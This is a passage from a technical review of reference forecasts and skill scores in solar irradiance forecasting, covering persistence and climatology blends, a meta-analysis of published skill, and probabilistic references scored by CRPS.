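The second test used half-hourly irradiance from 68 weather stations in Spain, with forecasts from 30 minutes to 6 hours ahead. The statistics came from two years of data, and the test used a third year. An extreme learning machine, a small neural network that trains quickly, had the lowest average RMSE and MAE at every horizon. It used the previous 48 hours of irradiance and no clear-sky model. Among the simple methods, the versions that follow the daily cycle were consistently more accurate than the plain versions, and the gap widened at longer horizons.

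These gains are mostly over plain persistence, which solar forecasters already knew was a weak reference after the first hour. Voyant and colleagues acknowledge that clear-sky persistence, an autoregressive model and the learning machine can all be more accurate under favourable conditions, and they recommend the simplified blend for its convenience. The station results support using the blend to replace plain persistence where no clear-sky model exists, but they do not show that it is harder to beat than the reference recommended in 2020.

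The weight (1 + r)/2 also depends on an assumption that irradiance does not satisfy. Voyant and colleagues derive it for a series with a constant mean and variance and with negligible correlation between the current value and the previous day's. To see the effect of a changing mean, let Δ be the difference in average irradiance between the current and target times of day, and keep their other assumptions. The mean square error of the blend is then

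MSE = s² (1 + w² + (1 − w)² − 2wr) + w² Δ²

The last term arises because the current value belongs to a different point in the day. The weight that minimises this expression is

w = (1 + r) / (2 + Δ²/s²)

This equals (1 + r)/2 only when Δ is zero. Suppose irradiance averages 300 W/m² at 09:00 and 550 W/m² at noon, with a standard deviation of 100 W/m² at both times and a correlation of 0.6 between the two times. The table compares forecasts issued at 09:00 for noon.

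| Forecast | Weight on the 09:00 value | RMSE (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain persistence | 1 | 266 |
| Blend with w = (1 + r)/2 | 0.80 | 217 |
| Yesterday's noon value | 0 | 141 |
| Blend with the best weight | 0.19 | 130 |
| Average for noon | 0 | 100 |
| Combined reference around the average for each hour | 0.60, on the deviation | 80 |

The simplified blend is better than plain persistence, as at the Spanish stations, but worse than copying yesterday's noon value. Over half an hour, the assumption adds little error. If the average changes by 50 W/m² and r is 0.95, the blend has an RMSE of 58 W/m², compared with 56 W/m² for the best weight.

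The general version of the weight adds Δ² to both the numerator and the denominator, so a larger change in the average gives the current value more weight. In the example, the weight would be 0.95, with an RMSE of 253 W/m². Minimising the squared error directly puts Δ² only in the denominator, because the previous day's value at the target hour has the same average as the value being forecast.

Even when the mean is constant, the blend is less accurate than the combined reference. Its mean square error is higher by s²(1 − r)²/2, because a single value from the day before is noisier than a long-run average. Its RMSE is 8% higher when r is 0.5 and 22% higher when r is zero. Voyant and colleagues describe the blend as free of training, but a forecaster needs past data to estimate r for each time of day. The forecaster could use the same data to calculate the average for each hour, and then use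 the more accurate reference in the last row of the table.

### One fixed reference or the hardest available

Researchers who want a single reference argue that its value comes from everyone using it. Alonso-Suárez and colleagues describe a compromise between adopting a more accurate method and keeping one already in wide use. They favour the combined reference because it is simple and sets a demanding standard. Yang hoped that journal editors would help establish it.

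*Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* disagrees, although Yang is one of its authors. It advises testing all the simple methods and using the best, or justifying the choice of another. At Nancy, in north-eastern France, exponential smoothing had a mean absolute scaled error 9% lower than the combined reference, averaged over horizons of one to ten hours. This measure divides the absolute error by that of a simple seasonal forecast. On the Greek island of Tilos, with measurements every 15 minutes on a tilted surface, persistence had an RMSE of 13.5% at the first step, against 19.3% for the combined reference. A model with an RMSE of 12% there would have a skill of 38% against the combined reference but only 11% against persistence.

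In theory the combined reference should not have a higher RMSE than persistence, so the Tilos result suggests that its assumptions failed. One possible cause is extreme index values at low sun. They reduce the estimated correlation, and the combined reference then gives the latest measurement too little weight during the rest of the day. Persistence had an RMSE of 117% of mean irradiance at 150 minutes, which also suggests that a few very large errors dominated the data.

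A reference that is harder to beat can also change the conclusion of a study. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Based Decision-Support Pipeline for Day-Ahead Photovoltaic Forecasting*, combined five machine-learning models to forecast solar output at a charging station in Southampton, England. Their main reference multiplied the previous day's ratio of output to irradiance by the target day's irradiance from a weather analysis. They also tested the combined reference. They evaluated everything twice, once with days from the whole record mixed at random, and once with training only on earlier days and testing on later ones. Daylight RMSE is expressed as a percentage of plant capacity.

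| Evaluation | Model | Weather-scaled persistence | Combined reference | Skill against weather-scaled persistence | Skill against combined reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random days | 12.42% | 18.07% | 18.18% | 31% | 32% |
| Later days only | 18.09% | 18.63% | 22.28% | 3% | 19% |

With the evaluation closer to real use, the model's skill is 19% or 3%, depending on the reference, and the 95% interval for the 3% runs from minus 6% to 11%. The weather-scaled reference is not naive in Murphy's sense, since a forecaster could not know the target day's irradiance in advance. But the model used the same weather analysis, so comparing it with this reference shows what the machine learning added. Because the record was short, the training data contained no days from the same month for 54% of the scored daylight hours in the later-days test. Climatology had to use averages from other months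 for those hours, which probably weakened the combined reference too.

If evaluators choose the reference that is hardest to beat by trying several methods on the test data, the chosen method's low error is partly luck, and the model's skill looks smaller than it would in later use. They can avoid this by choosing the reference using data from an earlier period, but the scores are still hard to compare across papers. At Ajaccio, a neural network with an RMSE of 20% one hour ahead would have a skill of 10% against persistence, 6% against the combined reference and 2% against the average of four simple forecasts. A reader who saw only the 2% could not tell whether a model with a skill of 6% in another paper was better.

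It is better to report both scores. The score against a fixed reference lets readers compare studies, and the score against the most accurate simple method at each horizon and for each error measure indicates whether the model is worth using. The combined reference is the best available fixed reference for RMSE comparisons, provided evaluators check that it is at least as accurate as persistence in their own data. For MAE, the evidence from Ajaccio and the Pampa Húmeda favours adding clear-sky persistence for forecasts up to about three hours ahead.

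Solar researchers have not fully adopted the 2020 recommendation. *SolarBench*, published in 2026, uses clear-sky persistence as its common reference. The choice of reference makes little difference at a horizon where the clear-sky index has a correlation of 0.9. At a correlation of 0.6, a model with a skill of 15% against clear-sky persistence would have about 5% against the combined reference.

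## How far the reference changes reported skill: a survey of published results

The examples so far come from formulas or single sites. Nguyen and Müsgens's 2022 meta-analysis covers the solar literature as a whole. It pools the results of many studies and estimates statistically how much each difference between the studies affects their results.

### Building the database

In January and February 2022, Nguyen and Müsgens searched Google Scholar for solar papers that mention a "skill score" or "forecast skill". They narrowed the results to 1,447 papers by checking titles and text snippets, then to 320 by reading abstracts. Most of the papers they dropped at the abstract stage did not propose a solar forecasting model. They read the 320 in full and excluded those with unsuitable skill scores or missing information, as well as 14 that forecast averages over periods longer than an hour.

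The remaining 188 papers, 118 on irradiance and 70 on plant output, supplied 4,687 skill scores, about 25 per paper, because most tested several models, sites or horizons. All the scores compare the forecast's RMSE with that of plain persistence, clear-sky persistence or the combined reference. They range from −95% to 96%, with a mean of 24% and a median of 21%.

For each score, Nguyen and Müsgens recorded the reference, horizon, climate zone, inputs, class of model, time step, lengths of the training and test periods, year of publication, and whether the forecast was of irradiance or power. They first fitted a regression whose slope can change at points chosen to suit the data. For the horizon, these points included 75 and 345 minutes, so they split the scores into three groups (up to one hour ahead, one to six hours, and more than six hours) and fitted a separate linear regression to each.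 They call the last group day-ahead, though it includes forecasts up to three days ahead.

### The gap between references

A linear regression estimates how much skill changes with one variable when the others stay the same. The next table gives the estimates for the choice of reference, in percentage points relative to skill against the combined reference. Standard errors are in brackets, and the ranges extend about two standard errors either side of each estimate.

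| Reference | Up to 1 hour | 1 to 6 hours | Over 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain persistence | +15.9 (3.5) | +51.5 (3.7) | +10.7 (2.4) |
| 95% range | 9 to 23 | 44 to 59 | 6 to 15 |
| Clear-sky persistence | +10.7 (3.4) | +27.3 (3.5) | +9.0 (2.6) |
| 95% range | 4 to 17 | 21 to 34 | 4 to 14 |

Suppose two papers evaluate three-hour-ahead forecasts made with the same kind of model and inputs in the same kind of climate, and one reports a skill of 10% against the combined reference. The regression predicts a skill of about 37% for the other if its reference is clear-sky persistence, and about 62% if its reference is plain persistence.

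Few modelling choices change reported skill as much as the choice of reference. Between one and six hours ahead, the most successful models were those Nguyen and Müsgens call ensemble-hybrid, which combine several methods in two ways. They scored 21.2 points above ordinary time-series models. Methods based on sky or satellite images scored 10.3 points above time-series models, and single machine-learning models scored about the same as time-series models. Local weather measurements added 9.1 points. Beyond six hours, data from weather models added 11.6 points, about as much as replacing the combined reference with plain persistence.

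Plain persistence and clear-sky persistence differ by 24 points between one and six hours ahead, when the sun's movement makes plain persistence very inaccurate. Beyond six hours they differ by less than 2 points, because the clear-sky correction adds little to a value copied from an earlier day, as at the plant in Porto.

The standard errors measure how far each estimate might be from the value that a much larger sample would give. They are probably too small, because the regression treats all 4,687 scores as independent, although scores from one paper usually share a site, a test period and a reference. If each paper supplied 25 scores, and those scores had a correlation of 0.3 after allowing for the other variables, the standard errors for the reference would need to be about three times as large. The gaps for horizons between one and six hours would still be clearly above zero, but those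 for clear-sky persistence in the other two groups would not.

The standard errors also suggest that few scores used the combined reference. Within each horizon group, the standard errors for plain and clear-sky persistence are nearly equal, as expected if most of the uncertainty came from the combined-reference scores that both are compared with. A rough calculation from their size gives a few dozen such scores in each group, which could come from a handful of papers. A small number would not be surprising, since Yang recommended the combined reference to solar researchers only in 2019.

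### Converting a score from one reference to another

These estimates are averages, so adding them to an individual score can give an impossible result. For example, a forecast with a skill of 80% against the combined reference could end up with a skill of 107% against clear-sky persistence, which is above the maximum of 100%. A reader who knows the errors of both references can convert the score exactly.

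Let S_A be the skill against reference A. The forecast's own error is then (1 − S_A) × RMSE_A, and dividing this by the error of reference B gives

S_B = 1 − (1 − S_A) × RMSE_A / RMSE_B

*Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* reports that, for forecasts three hours ahead at Ajaccio, clear-sky persistence has an RMSE of 40.2% of mean irradiance and the combined reference has an RMSE of 30.5%. A model with a skill of 30% against clear-sky persistence would have an RMSE of 0.7 × 40.2, or 28.1%, so its skill against the combined reference would be 1 − 28.1/30.5, or 8%.

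The table repeats the calculation for other horizons and also converts in the opposite direction.

| Horizon | RMSE of clear-sky persistence | RMSE of combined reference | 30% against clear-sky persistence becomes | 10% against combined reference becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22.1% | 21.3% | 27% | 13% |
| 2 hours | 31.8% | 27.7% | 20% | 22% |
| 3 hours | 40.2% | 30.5% | 8% | 32% |
| 4 hours | 47.6% | 32.5% | −3% | 39% |
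| 5 hours | 52.7% | 33.6% | −10% | 43% |
| 6 hours | 55.0% | 34.0% | −13% | 44% |

At this site, a model with 30% less error than clear-sky persistence four hours ahead is slightly less accurate than a weighted average of persistence and climatology.

The last column lets us check the meta-analysis, because the site, hours and model stay the same and only the reference changes. Between two and six hours ahead, a skill of 10% against the combined reference becomes 36% on average against clear-sky persistence. The gap of 26 percentage points is close to the 27.3 points Nguyen and Müsgens estimated. Part of the agreement may be luck, since Ajaccio is only one Mediterranean site, but the agreement would be hard to explain if the estimate came mainly from other differences between papers.

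The regression's estimate of 10.7 points for the first hour is less convincing. At Ajaccio the gap one hour ahead is 3 points, and the theory for a stationary series predicts a small gap whenever the clear-sky index has changed little. On Tilos, persistence was more accurate than the combined reference 15 minutes ahead. Some of the 10.7 points probably comes from differences between the papers that used the combined reference and those that did not.

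Readers can convert a skill score from one reference to another only if the paper reports the RMSE of both references, or the ratio of the two RMSEs, for the same hours and horizon. An average over several horizons is not enough. At Ajaccio the ratio rises from 1.04 at one hour to 1.62 at six hours, so an average skill for the first six hours could correspond to many different scores against the combined reference.

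If a paper doesn't report the error of one reference, the autocorrelation r of the clear-sky index can be used to estimate it from the error of the other. In a stationary series, the RMSE of clear-sky persistence is √(2/(1 + r)) times that of the combined reference. This estimate is rougher than a conversion from measured errors. At Ajaccio, for example, the RMSE of persistence five and six hours ahead is more than 1.41 times that of the combined reference, and 1.41 is the largest ratio the formula allows unless r is negative.

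If a paper does not report a reference error, a reader may be able to find one in *A Global Database for Quantifying Predictability of Solar Irradiance* (2021), which contains the errors of reference forecasts around the world, calculated from satellite records for 2000 to 2020. These errors may be smaller than those at a ground station, because satellite values average over an area and so usually fluctuate less than readings from a single sensor. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 75 W/m² at a ground station where the reference has an RMSE of 100 W/m², so its skill is 25%. If the reference's RMSE were 85 W/m² in the satellite record, the skill would appear to be 12%.

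### Why skill rises for the first six hours

Forecasts get less accurate as the horizon lengthens, but the skill scores in the database rise over the first six hours. Nguyen and Müsgens estimated that skill rises by 0.334 points a minute in the first hour, which is 15 points between 15 minutes and an hour ahead. They estimated a rise of 0.060 points a minute from one to six hours, or 18 points in total, and a fall of 0.004 points a minute beyond six hours, or about 6 points a day.

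Skill depends on the ratio of the forecast's error to the reference's, so it rises whenever the reference's error grows by a larger factor. At Ajaccio, between one and six hours ahead, the error of clear-sky persistence grows by a factor of 2.5 and that of the combined reference by 1.6. Suppose a model's RMSE rises over the same range from 20% of mean irradiance to 33%, a factor of 1.65. Its skill would rise from 10% to 40% against clear-sky persistence but fall from 6% to 3% against the combined reference.

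A rise in skill with horizon is therefore weak evidence about a model unless the reference is still a good forecast at the longer horizon. Even the combined reference, which uses no weather information, has a skill against clear-sky persistence at Ajaccio that rises from 4% one hour ahead to 38% six hours ahead.

The linear regressions give one slope for all three references, so they can't show how much of the rise comes from the weaker references. The flexible regression allows the slopes to differ, and for horizons under 75 minutes, skill against plain persistence rises 0.36 points a minute faster than skill against the other references.

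Beyond six hours, the reference's error stops growing. The combined reference approaches the average, whose error does not depend on the horizon, and persistence from an earlier day has a similar error for each hour of the target day. Weather models continue to lose accuracy, so skill falls. If the reference's RMSE stays at 35% while a forecast's rises from 24.5% to 26.5% when the horizon is a day longer, the skill falls from 30% to 24%, about the same drop per day as in the database.

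A model may therefore show higher skill at six hours than at 36 hours largely because the reference is poor at six hours, rather than because the model is better suited to the shorter horizon. Readers can use RMSE to compare a model's performance across horizons, but skill is comparable only between models at the same horizon.

### Short test periods

The test periods in the database range from one day to four years, with a median of 350 days. For each extra day of testing, skill was lower by 0.011 points for forecasts up to one hour ahead and by 0.008 points for forecasts one to six hours ahead. At these rates, a paper that tested for a month would report skill about 3.7 points higher in the shorter range and 2.7 points higher in the longer range than one that tested for a year.

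These straight-line estimates probably understate the effect of very short tests. In the flexible regression, skill falls steeply as the test period grows to about 180 days, and test length makes no significant difference beyond a year.

Nguyen and Müsgens attribute the pattern to "cherry picking", in which researchers report results from a favourable period. They had reached the same conclusion in *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* (2021), an earlier survey of errors in plant output forecasts. For that survey, they reviewed 180 papers and collected 1,136 results, and they recommended testing for at least a year.

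Wheatcroft showed that the average MSE skill of two equally good systems is too low in short trials, so chance alone would not obviously raise the scores. Higher skill in short tests therefore points to some kind of selection, though not necessarily a deliberate one. Researchers may, for example, publish the summer campaign in which their camera worked well and leave out the winter one.

At horizons beyond six hours the effect reverses, and each extra day of testing adds 0.018 points to reported skill, or 6 points between a month and a year. Nguyen and Müsgens suggest that the references get worse over long test periods. A year includes changeable seasons in which yesterday's weather is a poor guide, and weather models can anticipate many of those changes. Selection and seasonal variety may both affect every group, and which has the larger effect may depend on the horizon.

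### Climate

A skill score is meant to adjust for how hard each site is to forecast, because the reference is also less accurate at harder sites. Khan and colleagues still give this as a reason to compare studies by skill rather than raw error. The meta-analysis only partly supports this argument. With warm temperate climates as the baseline, skill was 5 to 7 points higher in equatorial climates and 2 to 4 points higher in arid ones. In snow climates it was 8 points higher for forecasts up to an hour ahead, with no clear difference at longer horizons. In polar climates it was 20 points lower up to an hour ahead and 8 points lower beyond six hours.

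Nguyen and Müsgens contrast these results with an earlier study that found larger errors in equatorial and snow climates. They suggest that a good model has more room to improve on the reference in a difficult climate. Judging by the polar results, it has little room to do so where the sky rarely changes.

More recent measurements point the same way. Lauret, Le Gal La Salle and David (2025), in *Estimating Day-Ahead Solar Forecast Errors from Site-Specific Variability*, compared sites by the standard deviation of the hour-to-hour change in the clear-sky index, which is essentially the error of clear-sky persistence one hour ahead. At 60 sites around the world, its correlation with the RMSE of day-ahead forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF was 0.72. They fitted the line

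RMSE = 661.48 × variability − 2.12

with the RMSE in W/m². The constant is close to zero, so on average the forecast error is almost proportional to the variability, and the ratio of the two hardly changes between sites. If every site lay on this line, a score that divided one by the other would remove the difference in difficulty.

However, with a correlation of 0.72, variability accounts for only about half of the variance in the errors. For sites with a variability of 0.20, Lauret and colleagues' 95% range for the error runs from 92 to 171 W/m². The same forecasting system could therefore score very differently at two sites with the same variability, as in the earlier example of weather fronts and afternoon clouds.

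### What the comparison between papers can establish

Nguyen and Müsgens compared scores from different papers, in which researchers chose their own references. Those who chose the combined reference may also have tested on longer records or tuned their models less closely to the test data, which would lower their scores regardless of the reference. The regression can adjust for the variables in the database but not for how carefully researchers worked. The Ajaccio figures suggest that this matters most for the first hour.

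The regressions explain 21% of the variance in skill up to an hour ahead, 51% between one and six hours, and 46% beyond. The recorded variables therefore predict very little about an individual score in the first hour. Nguyen and Müsgens name several influences they had too little data to include, such as camera quality, plant size and whether the panels follow the sun.

The definitions of the references also add uncertainty. Nguyen and Müsgens define climatology as the average of the whole sample. This constant ignores the sun's position, and blending it with clear-sky persistence gives a weaker reference than blending clear-sky indices. Their formula also allows any blending weight between 0 and 1. If some of the papers used such blends, their scores against the combined reference would be too high, and the true gap would be larger than the regression estimate. Their formula for plain persistence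 repeats the value from one time step earlier, whatever the horizon. Taken literally, it would score a six-hour-ahead forecast against a reference measured only an hour before the target time. The gap of 51.5 points makes it unlikely that many papers did this, because such a recent measurement would be hard to beat.

The exclusions also limit the results. The 96 papers excluded for using another measure or reference include those that scored their models by MAE, for which clear-sky persistence is a stronger reference. The search did not cover papers that gave only RMSE, without a skill score. It also missed many unsuccessful models, since researchers seldom publish a new method that fails to beat the reference.

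### The rise in skill over the years

Skill rose with the year of publication, by 1.8 percentage points a year for forecasts up to an hour ahead, 1.5 points for one to six hours ahead, and 1.2 points for longer horizons. A rise in skill from 20% to 21.8% means the forecast's RMSE fell by about 2% relative to the same reference. Nguyen and Müsgens describe the trend as substantial progress, particularly in recent years. In the flexible regression, skill rose 3 points between 2006 and 2019 and 10 points between 2021 and 2022.

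The figures for the beginning and end of the period are based on very few papers. The database contains one paper from 2006 and no others until 2011. Only 11 of the 188 papers are from 2022, because the search ended that February. A 10-point jump in one year could easily be due to which papers happened to appear in those weeks.

The longer trend is better supported, and better models probably explain part of it. The regression compares papers with the same class of model, inputs and reference, so the trend is not just the result of a shift towards image-based methods or weaker references. But more tuning on the test data could also contribute, as could reviewers expecting each new method to beat the last. The trend also depends on the estimated gap between references. If the combined reference became more common in later papers, the regression raised their scores by that gap before estimating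 the trend, so overestimating the gap would exaggerate the progress.

Researchers could measure progress more directly by running old and new models on the same data and comparing their RMSEs, without a reference forecast. Published skill scores cannot replace that test, because the sites, years and measurement quality changed along with the models.

### Later surveys and wind power

Nguyen and Müsgens later presented a larger survey, *Forecasting Solar PV*, at a conference. The abstract describes 5,823 results from 500 papers. These totals are the sums of their two earlier surveys (1,136 results from 180 papers and 4,687 from 320), so the new survey appears to contain no additional papers. Nguyen and Müsgens repeat the advice to test for at least a year and warn against applying results from well-studied markets, such as the United States and Western Europe, to North Africa and the Middle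 East.

The closest equivalent for wind, *Evaluation Metrics for Wind Power Forecasts*, covers more than a hundred papers but compares their errors as percentages of capacity instead of their skill. It therefore gives no estimate of how much the reference matters. It does supply a quantity that helps with a related conversion, the ratio of RMSE to MAE, called the error dispersion factor. If D_f is this ratio for the forecast and D_r is the ratio for the reference, then

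1 − RMSE skill = (1 − MAE skill) × D_f / D_r

In the first wind farm example, persistence had an RMSE of 100 kW and an MAE of 90 kW, so D_r was 1.11. The tested forecast had an RMSE and an MAE of 80 kW, so D_f was 1. Its MAE skill of 11% therefore converts to an RMSE skill of 20%. Readers need both ratios to make this conversion, but most papers that report a single skill score give neither.

Few studies measure how wind references differ on the same data. In one of them, *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS) for calibrating wind speed/power* (2021), climatology had a mean absolute error only 3% lower than that of persistence at 69 weather stations, for wind speeds 24 to 48 hours ahead. A forecast with 30% skill against persistence would therefore have 28% skill against climatology. At the Tararua wind farm, by contrast, a constant forecast had an RMSE 22% lower than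 that of persistence at 48 hours, so 30% skill against persistence would become 10% against the constant forecast.

The two comparisons use different error measures, and the persistence forecast at the weather stations was the mean of an ensemble of values. Averaging removes some of the noise in a single measurement, which probably explains most of the difference. Two wind papers could therefore both report next-day skill "against persistence" but use references of very different strength.

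A survey of wind skill scores would face the same difficulty as the solar one. Effenberger and Ludwig also note that many wind studies use confidential data. Other researchers cannot calculate a missing reference error for those farms. Most of the open datasets that Effenberger and Ludwig list cover at least a year, so someone could calculate the errors of persistence, climatology and the combined reference for each of them at every horizon. Researchers who later tested a model on one of these datasets could quote all three errors without having to calculate them.

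## References for probabilistic forecasts, 2015 to 2026

Every reference described so far forecasts a single value. Grid operators deciding how much reserve power to hold also want to know how far output might fall short of that value. A probabilistic forecast gives them a distribution, often as a set of quantiles or an ensemble (a collection of equally likely values). Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz (2023), in *Probabilistic solar forecasting*, consider the move to such forecasts arguably the most critical recent development in the field. Evaluators need a reference that is also a distribution, because the usual error measure for probabilistic forecasts puts a single value at a disadvantage.

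### The continuous ranked probability score

The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below x, and let y be the measured outcome. A perfect forecast would have F equal to 0 everywhere below y and 1 from y upwards. The CRPS adds up the squared gap between this step and the forecast:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x − y))² dx

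where H is the step, 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. Evaluators average the result over all forecasts. Lower is better, and the unit is that of the quantity being forecast.

Suppose an ensemble has four members, 300, 400, 500 and 600 W/m², and the station then measures 520 W/m².

| Range (W/m²) | F | H | Squared gap | Squared gap × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 to 400 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 | 6.25 |
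| 400 to 500 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 500 to 520 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 | 11.25 |
| 520 to 600 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0625 | 5 |

The CRPS is the sum of the last column, 47.5 W/m². A shortcut for ensembles gives the same number by taking the average distance between the members and the outcome, here 110 W/m², and subtracting half the average distance between the members. The second average, which counts every pair in both orders and each member with itself, is 125 W/m², so the CRPS is 110 − 62.5 = 47.5 W/m².

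For a single-value forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. Forecasting only the ensemble's median, 450 W/m², would therefore score 70. The full ensemble scores 32% better because it spreads its probability over several values.

This gain appears in real forecasts too. In *The added value of combining solar irradiance data and forecasts*, Lauret, Alonso-Suárez and colleagues (2024) compared eight probabilistic methods at European sites. The CRPS of each method was 21% to 28% below the MAE of its own median, close to the theoretical 29% for a normal distribution with the right spread. A researcher who scored a distribution against ordinary clear-sky persistence could therefore report a skill of about 25% without a better central forecast.

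### The persistence ensemble

In 2015, Stefano Alessandrini and colleagues proposed the persistence ensemble, a simple distribution that treats the most recent measurements as equally likely outcomes. For solar forecasts, its members are recent values of the clear-sky index, each multiplied by the clear-sky irradiance at the target time.

The evaluator has to decide how many past values to include in a persistence ensemble. At the invented wind farm from the first section, hourly output from 11:00 to 15:00 was 600, 560, 480, 400 and 240 kW. A persistence ensemble issued at 14:00 for 15:00 has a CRPS of 160 kW with one member, 180 kW with two, 204 kW with three and 228 kW with four. Each older value makes the reference worse because it is further from the outcome.

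Under broken cloud, including older readings improves the reference forecast. If the last four readings of the clear-sky index were 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the next is 0.8, a forecast from the latest reading alone has a CRPS of 0.40. Using the last two readings gives 0.125, and using all four gives 0.09.

A small ensemble also scores worse because of its size. If its M members are independent draws from the same distribution as the outcome, its average CRPS is (1 + 1/M) times that of the full distribution. If the full distribution would score 50 W/m² and a model scores 40 W/m², the model's skill is 33% against an ensemble of five such members and 22% against an ensemble of fifty. Members taken from recent measurements resemble each other, so the effect of adding more also depends on the weather.

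Doubleday, Van Scyoc Hernandez and Hodge (2020) found in *Benchmark Probabilistic Solar Forecasts* that the references used in probabilistic solar studies varied widely. Their code shows how many choices a persistence ensemble involves. The function *forecast_PeEn_intrahour* lets the user set the number of past hours, such as one or two. Each morning it starts with a single clear-sky forecast and begins to collect members only after the first hour. On a cloudy morning, this makes the reference very easy to beat.

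### A distribution for each time of day

Dazhi Yang argued in *A universal benchmarking method for probabilistic solar irradiance forecasting* (2019) that such choices made skill scores hard or even impossible to interpret. Yang proposed the complete-history persistence ensemble instead. For a 10:00 forecast, the evaluator collects the clear-sky index at 10:00 on every past day in the record and multiplies each value by the clear-sky irradiance at the target time. One year of data gives 365 members, so the small-ensemble penalty almost disappears.

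Despite its name, Yang's reference is a climatology, because it gives the latest measurement no more weight than any other. Its CRPS is therefore the same for ten minutes ahead as for tomorrow. Skill measured against it falls as the forecast loses accuracy, so readers can compare scores at different horizons. With the point references of the previous section, reported skill often rose with the horizon because the reference got worse.

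The CRPS of the complete-history reference depends on the site and the time step. At Sioux Falls, South Dakota, it is 86.8 W/m² with five-minute data, 74.3 with hourly data and 65.0 with three-hourly data. The records cover partly different years, but most of the decrease probably comes from averaging out passing clouds.

The cost of a fixed score is that the reference is weak at short horizons. Suppose the clear-sky index is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and its correlation over the horizon is r. A forecaster who knows only the latest value and the long-run statistics would centre the distribution on the combined reference and give it a standard deviation of s√(1 − r²). The CRPS of a well-calibrated normal forecast is 0.56 times its standard deviation, so

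CRPS skill against the complete-history reference = 1 − √(1 − r²)

This is 56% when r is 0.9, 29% when r is 0.7 and 13% when r is 0.5, all from past measurements alone.

### Ten references at seven American stations

Doubleday and colleagues tested the options on 2018 data from SURFRAD, a network of seven stations in the United States that measure irradiance. They compared ten variants at two time scales: forecasts within the hour, and forecasts with hourly resolution. *kdayday/solarbenchmarks* (2020), the documentation of their code, lists six classes:

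- climatology
- the complete-history ensemble
- the persistence ensemble
- ensembles from a weather model
- a normal distribution built from a forecast's past errors
- the Markov-chain mixture

The Markov-chain mixture divides irradiance into levels and, according to Solar Daily, calculates the probability of each level in later periods. If the sky is clear now, the forecast assigns most of the probability to the clear levels. Over many steps, such a chain's probabilities normally settle at the long-run share of time spent in each level. The forecast therefore moves from something like persistence towards climatology, as the combined reference does for single values.

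*Short-Term Solar Irradiance Forecasting Using Calibrated Probabilistic Models* (Zelikman, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reprinted the scores of the strongest references and compared them with those of a new model, NGBoost, which builds its distribution from many small decision trees. The table gives CRPS in W/m² for five-minute values, averaged over horizons up to one hour, and the skill calculated from it.

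| Station | Complete history | Persistence ensemble | Markov chain | NGBoost | Skill against complete history | Skill against persistence ensemble | Skill against Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondville | 92.1 | 52.8 | 48.7 | 40.5 | 56% | 23% | 17% |
| Boulder | 91.3 | 61.6 | 51.6 | 45.9 | 50% | 25% | 11% |
| Desert Rock | 47.3 | 35.2 | 29.4 | 27.9 | 41% | 21% | 5% |
| Fort Peck | 77.0 | 46.3 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 55% | 25% | 13% |
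| Goodwin Creek | 98.4 | 59.7 | 52.5 | 44.8 | 54% | 25% | 15% |
| Penn State | 98.1 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 46.0 | 53% | 23% | 13% |
| Sioux Falls | 86.8 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 37.9 | 56% | 21% | 8% |

The Markov chain alone has a skill of 38% to 53% against the complete-history reference. If a paper reported only the 56% at Bondville, readers would credit NGBoost with a gain that comes mostly from knowing the current sky conditions. The smallest differences are uncertain because Zelikman and colleagues scored NGBoost on random samples of 2,000 points, while the references were scored on the 2018 daytime record.

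For hourly values one to six hours ahead, the strongest references at most stations used forecasts from ECMWF, the European weather centre. One was its ensemble of 51 model runs, and the other was a normal distribution around a single run, with a spread taken from a year of forecast errors at the same time of day. At Penn State, NGBoost had a skill of 29% against the complete-history reference, −2% against the ensemble and −7% against the normal distribution.

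The order reverses at Desert Rock, where the complete-history reference has a CRPS of 37.7 W/m², the weather ensemble 39.2 and the normal distribution 42.5. Where the sky is usually clear, a forecast based on past days can be more accurate than an uncorrected weather ensemble.

Doubleday and colleagues advise practitioners to choose references that properly show gains in reliability and sharpness. A forecast is reliable if events it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and sharp if its distribution is narrow. By their scores, the Markov chain is the hardest reference to beat within the hour. For hourly values, an evaluator would need to check both a weather-based reference and a historical one.

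Weather ensembles have two drawbacks as references. ECMWF's data are proprietary, so the *kdayday/solarbenchmarks* code on GitHub provides scripts for people with access and skips those references for everyone else. Raw ensembles are also often unreliable, so part of the skill measured against them may come from correcting their spread. Doubleday, Kleiber and colleagues report a CRPS skill of 2% to 36% over a raw ensemble four hours ahead, which can't be compared with a skill against climatology. The Solar Forecast Arbiter, an evaluation platform documented by EPRI, uses a persistence ensemble as its reference an hour ahead and a weather ensemble a day ahead.

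The line between references and competing models is also unclear. *Probabilistic solar forecasting benchmarks on a standardized dataset at Folsom, California* (2020) presents five reference methods: the complete-history ensemble, the Markov chain, least squares, quantile regression and the analogue ensemble, which uses the outcomes of similar past forecasts. Other researchers propose the last three as forecasting methods in their own right.

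### Grouping hours by clear-sky irradiance

The complete-history reference groups 10:00 in December with 10:00 in June. Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2021), in *A new climatology reference model to benchmark probabilistic solar forecasts*, found that this grouping matters at high latitudes. At Toravere, Estonia, the clear-sky index for the same three hours of the day had clearly different distributions in winter and summer.

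Clear-sky dependent climatology (CSD-CLIM) groups past measurements by clear-sky irradiance, in 30 bins of 40 W/m². If the clear-sky model gives 500 W/m² for the target time, the forecast is the distribution of all irradiance values measured when clear-sky irradiance was between 480 and 520 W/m². Its score barely changes once there are more than about 20 bins.

An evaluator can compute the score without issuing any forecasts. Let o(x) be the share of past values at or below x in a bin. The CRPS of a forecast that always gives this distribution is

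UNC = ∫ o(x) (1 − o(x)) dx

and the score of the whole reference is the average over the bins, weighted by how often each occurs. With a single bin, the result is the CRPS of an overall climatology that ignores the sun's position.

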